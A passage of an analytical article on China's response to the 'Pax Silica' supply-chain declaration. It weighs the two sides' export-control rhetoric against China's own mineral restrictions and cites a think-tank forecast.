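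The signers can answer that every government has the right to choose its suppliers and decide what it sells. In the founding declaration, published by the Lithuanian government, members call a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". Science and Technology Daily makes a similar case for China, saying the country will not "surrender control over critical technologies and capabilities to others". Both sides want to depend less on foreign suppliers, and each objects when the other tries to do so.

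### China's own export restrictions

Two days before the signing, the foreign ministry said China "consistently opposes the abuse of export control measures" that disrupt global supply chains, according to a headline in a Beijing Daily briefing summary. The word "abuse" allows China to condemn American controls while keeping its own. Neither the commentary of 24 November nor the video the next day mentions China's rare earth licences or its restrictions on exports to Japan.

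Zhang asks technologically advanced countries to provide "open, stable and predictable public goods". American policy on chip sales has hardly been predictable, but China's short-term suspensions of its mineral controls are no more predictable.

In an early assessment, *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’*, the London think tank BISI predicted that China would criticise Pax Silica for dividing technology markets and build up its own capacity in AI hardware and mineral processing. By early December 2026, China had apparently taken no trade measure against the signers in response to the declaration. It extended the pause in one of its mineral export bans on the day the first commentary appeared.
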